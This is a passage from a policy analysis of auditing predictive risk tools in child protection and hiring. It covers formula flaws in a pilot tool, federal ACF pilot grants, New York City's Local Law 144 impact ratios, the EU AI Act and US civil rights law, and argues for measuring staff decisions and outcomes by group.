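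The auditors found serious problems from the formula alone. It had only nine inputs, and age had the largest weight. When they tested it on invented cases, a newborn reported because of a parent's drug or alcohol abuse scored 6 out of 10, while a 12-year-old with a single report for something like skipping school scored 7. In the pilot, a social worker rated a two-year-old with suspected neglect 9, and kept that rating after the tool gave the child the lowest possible score.

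The target was also questionable. The developers counted children as maltreated if, within six months of a report, they entered care, were the subject of a severe new report, or received preventive help. By law, that help can be as mild as a place in a youth club, and the documents do not specify which kinds the developers counted. Social workers influence both placements and preventive help, so a high score could prompt a worker to arrange one of them, which would then make the score look correct.

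Some of the auditors' other criticisms are weaker. They stress that a 17-year-old whom nobody has reported would score 8, but the tool was meant only for children with a report. They also object that the developers standardized the data before setting some aside for testing, which can make a model look too accurate, but with about 120,000 records this probably made little difference. Most importantly, the auditors could not check whether older children had the predicted outcomes more often. Without outcome data, an outsider can show that a formula gives strange results but cannot measure how often it is wrong or whom the errors affect.

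### Cost, privacy and independence

Some parts of a full audit are expensive, especially reading files and linking hospital records, and agencies may object to the cost. But software can log scores, decisions and reasons at little cost, and without those logs the information can't be recovered later. An agency can also calculate the sample size it needs first, to avoid paying for an analysis with too few cases to give a clear answer.

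The privacy objection is more serious, because to learn whether the agency treats families fairly, auditors have to link even more records about people who never agreed to it. The Los Angeles researchers linked death records to child protection records under a data-sharing agreement and analysed them without names. Auditors should do the same, keep the linked data away from caseworkers and avoid publishing table cells that count very few people. A table of disabled Native American parents in one office could identify a family even without names.

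Vendors can block access too. The company behind the Barcelona platform did not disclose how the platform matched and ranked candidates, even to the agency that used it. An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) proposes that public contracts guarantee access to documentation, records of changes, incident reports and independent testing.

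The people with the best data for an audit are usually those who built the tool, so auditors with good access tend not to be independent. Los Angeles County DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024) reported that the pilot had not increased racial disparities, and used this to support a permanent expansion. The agency had worked on the analysis with the Children's Data Network, the research group that led the model's development. The finding could still be correct, but someone without a stake in the tool should be able to repeat the analysis. The county had previously allowed researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to check the model separately, and they confirmed its accuracy by race, but they checked only the score, not what staff did with it.

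Outside auditors can also be constrained. In Barcelona, the funding terms limited the audit to bias and fairness, so Galdón-Clavell noted possible privacy and governance problems but did not measure them. An agency can protect an audit's independence by letting someone else choose the auditors, publishing the audit plan before anyone sees the results, and giving up any right to approve the report.

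### Can an audit approve the wrong goal?

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit can do harm if it begins after an agency has decided what to predict. Their main example is a tool that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. An auditor who checked only how well the tool predicted costs might have approved it.

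They want auditors to ask who chose the goal, who controls the system, who benefits, who is harmed by errors, and who can contest a decision. These questions suit child protection because a model can predict removals accurately for every group even in an agency that removes too many children, or too few. Measuring injuries and comparing decisions in cases with equal need both help, because neither assumes the model's target is right. But no measurement can settle how many unneeded investigations are acceptable to prevent one serious injury, so someone still has to decide that.

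Auditors can recalculate the scores with different targets and report which families the tool would flag with each one. If predicting injuries would flag many fewer Black families than predicting removals, the agency would have to explain why it prefers to predict removals. Parents and others affected could then argue about the target before the agency adopts the tool.

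## Do current laws and grants require such audits?

Four sets of rules might require an agency to audit its whole decision pipeline: the conditions on federal child welfare grants, New York City's law on hiring software, the European Union's AI Act, and US civil rights law. None requires the agency to regularly compare its staff's decisions, or the results for the people affected, across groups.

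| Rule | Compare scores by group? | Compare staff decisions? | Compare later results? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal child welfare grants | No | No | No | Awarded in August 2026 |
| New York City hiring law | Yes, by race and sex | No | No | In force but poorly enforced |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | In part | No | No | Main duties postponed |
| US civil rights and disability law | No regular duty | No regular duty | No regular duty | In force, mostly applied after a complaint |

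### The federal brief and the ten pilots

The March 2026 issue brief from the Administration for Children and Families is non-binding advice. It states that trials and other studies show that predictive models could "reduce disparities", among other benefits. (The agency's later grant announcement mistakenly dates the brief to March 2025.) Studies of how the tools affect racial gaps have had mixed or uncertain results, so new pilots would be a good opportunity to test that claim.

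The agency offered $6 million for such pilots in May 2026 (*ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*). It received 21 applications and chose ten jurisdictions. *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (OFA Peer TA, 2026), a federal notice of August 13, lists them as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets about $600,000 for a three-year project due to start on September 30. According to StateScoop, some will use models to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or reducing paperwork.

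The funding notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), requires grant recipients to monitor the model over time, explain how they will recalibrate it, check whether its risk thresholds suit the area, and give staff opportunities to override it. They must also set up governance, involve families and the public, and report on performance twice a year. These conditions are useful, and several concern what happens after the model produces a score.

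But the notice does not require results broken down by race, income or disability at any step. A state could report that its model had become more accurate and that staff had overridden it in 15 percent of cases, without checking whether the overrides disadvantaged one group. The notice mentions bias mainly as a subject in which applicants should have experience.

Evaluation is also worth only 10 of the 120 points in the scoring, compared with 40 for organisational capacity. Applicants could get another 10 points for joining, or promising to join, the administration's "A Home for Every Child" initiative. They had to state what share of the money would go to evaluation, but the notice sets no minimum.

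One clause may even discourage comparisons by race. It bars grantees, to the extent the law permits, from spending the money on diversity, equity and inclusion activities, including "DEI- or DEIA-related research". It is unclear from the notice whether this covers a table of screen-in rates by race. There is a good argument that it should not, because such a table does not change how any family is treated and could help the state detect illegal discrimination. A cautious state might still leave the table out or pay for it with other money.

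Nebraska and Indiana have announced the first public plans, and neither announcement includes a comparison between groups, though either state could add one. Nebraska will build its system in-house instead of buying one, which should make it easier to examine, and will "evaluate implementation and outcomes", according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026). Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026) lists similar activities.

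The tools could also spread well beyond the pilots. Alex Adams, who heads the federal agency, told StateScoop that any state can already get federal funding for half of certain costs.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires an audit that compares groups. Before an employer uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote, an independent auditor must have checked the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The rule that sets out the audit's calculations took effect on July 5, 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

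The auditor calculates two figures under New York City's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*. The selection rate is the share of a group that the tool selects or puts in a given class. The impact ratio compares that rate with the rate for the most selected group:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90, which is above the 0.80 that US regulators use as a rough threshold for possible discrimination. Recruiters then read the recommended applications and interview 30 of the men and 18 of the women. The impact ratio for interviews is 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60, well below the threshold. The required audit covers only the ratio for recommendations.

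*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, also objects that the audits cover only race and gender, so they would not reveal, for instance, that a tool rejects disabled applicants. The law does require auditors to report how many people they left out because their race or sex was unknown.

Many tools that only advise may fall outside the law. The law firm Proskauer concludes that the law probably covers a tool only if its output is the only factor in the decision or the most important one. If so, an employer whose recruiters weigh a score alongside other factors may need no audit, although unequal human responses to the score matter most in such cases.

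The law would require New York City's child protection agency to get an audit of software that ranked its job applicants, but not of the model that chooses which families get a more intensive investigation. The city requires that model to appear in a yearly public list. The list depends on agencies reporting their own tools, a weakness that state auditors criticised in 2026, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

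Few employers seem to publish hiring audits. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2 percent of the 500 largest American companies. Some of the others may not use a tool that the law covers, so this figure doesn't measure how many companies break it.

The audits that employers publish may also overrepresent good results. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a study that found audit reports for 14 of 267 employers, most of them showing tools above the 0.80 threshold. The researchers suspected that employers with worse results kept them private, because publishing evidence of discrimination could lead to a lawsuit that costs more than the fine for not publishing.

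Enforcement has also been weak. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In August 2026, the law still applied, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described gaps in its enforcement.

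### Human oversight and impact assessments in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring and for deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The Act's list of high-risk systems does not explicitly include child protection screening, so it is uncertain whether a tool like Allegheny County's would count.

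Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, and override them. Developers must also check their training data for bias. But Article 14 concerns whether staff can override a score, so an agency could comply fully while its staff overrode scores mostly for one group. This is a real concern, because some hiring and banking professionals in the European experiment departed from fair advice partly to suit their own preferences.

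Article 27 requires public bodies, among others, to assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to Ragnedda and Ruiu, they must set out how they will use the system, which groups it will affect, what the risks are, and how people can get mistakes put right. The Act only encourages them to involve the affected groups "where appropriate".

The Article 27 assessment is broader than New York's audit because it covers the decision process as well as the score, but it is mainly a forecast. Amsterdam discovered the new bias in its welfare model only by running a pilot and counting the errors by group, and Article 27 does not expressly require such a test.

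These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Ragnedda and Ruiu reported that month that a political agreement had postponed them while officials finish the standards and guidance. The European Commission had originally proposed letting the duties for systems such as hiring and benefits tools start as late as December 2027.

### Civil rights and disability law

US civil rights law covers the final decision, whatever mix of software and staff produced it. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money, including those run by state child protection agencies. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act forbid discrimination against disabled people. The new grants don't change this, and the funding notice requires recipients to obey all federal laws that apply to the money.

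These laws forbid discrimination but do not require regular audits to detect it. Investigations often start with a complaint, such as the disability complaint against Allegheny County. A family can complain about its own treatment, but it cannot see that supervisors override high scores more often for other families.

The legal options also depend on what kind of unfairness an audit finds. Title VI directly forbids different treatment because of race, such as supervisors closing high-scoring cases for white families while investigating Black families with the same score. A rule that displays the highest score in the household treats everyone alike, so it could be challenged only for its unequal effects, which is much harder. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private citizens cannot sue under Title VI over unequal effects alone. In December 2025 the Justice Department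 removed the provisions on unequal effects from its own Title VI regulations, so federal officials are less likely to press agencies about such rules.

### The case for a stronger duty

The main argument for requiring more is that agencies rarely measure these things voluntarily. FREOPP (2026), a think tank that supports predictive models in child protection, calls transparency and continuing oversight "best practices", but an agency can skip them when money is short or the results might be embarrassing. In New York, few audits appeared even though the law required publication.

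A narrow audit duty can also mislead the public. Ragnedda and Ruiu call it "bias laundering" when an audit makes a questionable choice of what to predict seem legitimate, though they don't suggest that auditors intend this. A hiring tool with a ratio of 0.90 passes its audit, but few readers of the summary will realise that nobody checked whom the recruiters interviewed.

They argue that governments could add stronger checks to existing impact assessments, purchasing reviews and public registers without creating a new regulator. They also see the European delay as a chance to improve the assessments. In the United States, the simplest step would be to require any agency that uses federal money for a predictive model to report decisions and later outcomes by group. States already send the federal government records that include children's race, so the extra work would mostly be linking these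 records to scores and overrides.

### The case against, and the cost of waiting

Opponents can point out that delay also harms people. Without a model, agencies still make decisions, using judgment and manual tools. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services notes that these tools must be short enough for busy workers to complete, and the funding notice cites growing evidence that many of them predict poorly. FREOPP therefore asks whether workers should go on making "life-and-death decisions" without all the information available. The Michigan research on screeners and investigators found that unaided decisions can also be biased.

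A duty that applies only to computed scores could make this worse. An agency that keeps its paper checklist would face no audit, while one that adopts a better model would have to publish every gap it found and might have to defend itself in court, so some agencies would sensibly keep the checklist. The remedy is to apply the same duty to all screening decisions, whether or not staff use a model.

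The argument about delay is strongest against rules that forbid an agency to use a tool until it has proved the tool fair, and much weaker against a duty to measure results after launch. Suppose a county thinks a new tool has a 60 percent chance of preventing 20 serious injuries a year and a 40 percent chance of causing 20 more. Suppose also that one year of study would show which is true.

| Policy over five years | Expected injuries prevented |
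|---|---|
| Start now and never check | 5 × (12 − 8) = 20 |
| Study for a year, then start only if the tool helps | 4 × 12 = 48 |
| Start now, check for a year, and stop if the tool harms | 4 + 4 × 12 = 52 |

In this example, waiting a year leads to 4 additional injuries, while never checking leads to 32. The numbers are invented, and a county nearly certain that its tool would help would gain less from checking. The same reasoning applies to unequal treatment, which an agency is even less likely to notice without measuring it.

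Small agencies have a better objection, because a uniform audit requirement would make many of them pay for inconclusive reports. A law could instead require every agency to log scores, decisions and reasons in the same format, and require the state to analyse the pooled records. Most of the ten pilots are statewide agencies, so they could do this from the start.

A model is only one influence on these decisions. Linda Spears, who leads the Child Welfare League of America, told Route Fifty in *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) that such a tool can be useful but won't fix every cause of poor decisions, especially during a staffing crisis. An agency with a tight budget may have to choose between an audit and another investigator, which is a reason to keep the required measurements few and inexpensive.
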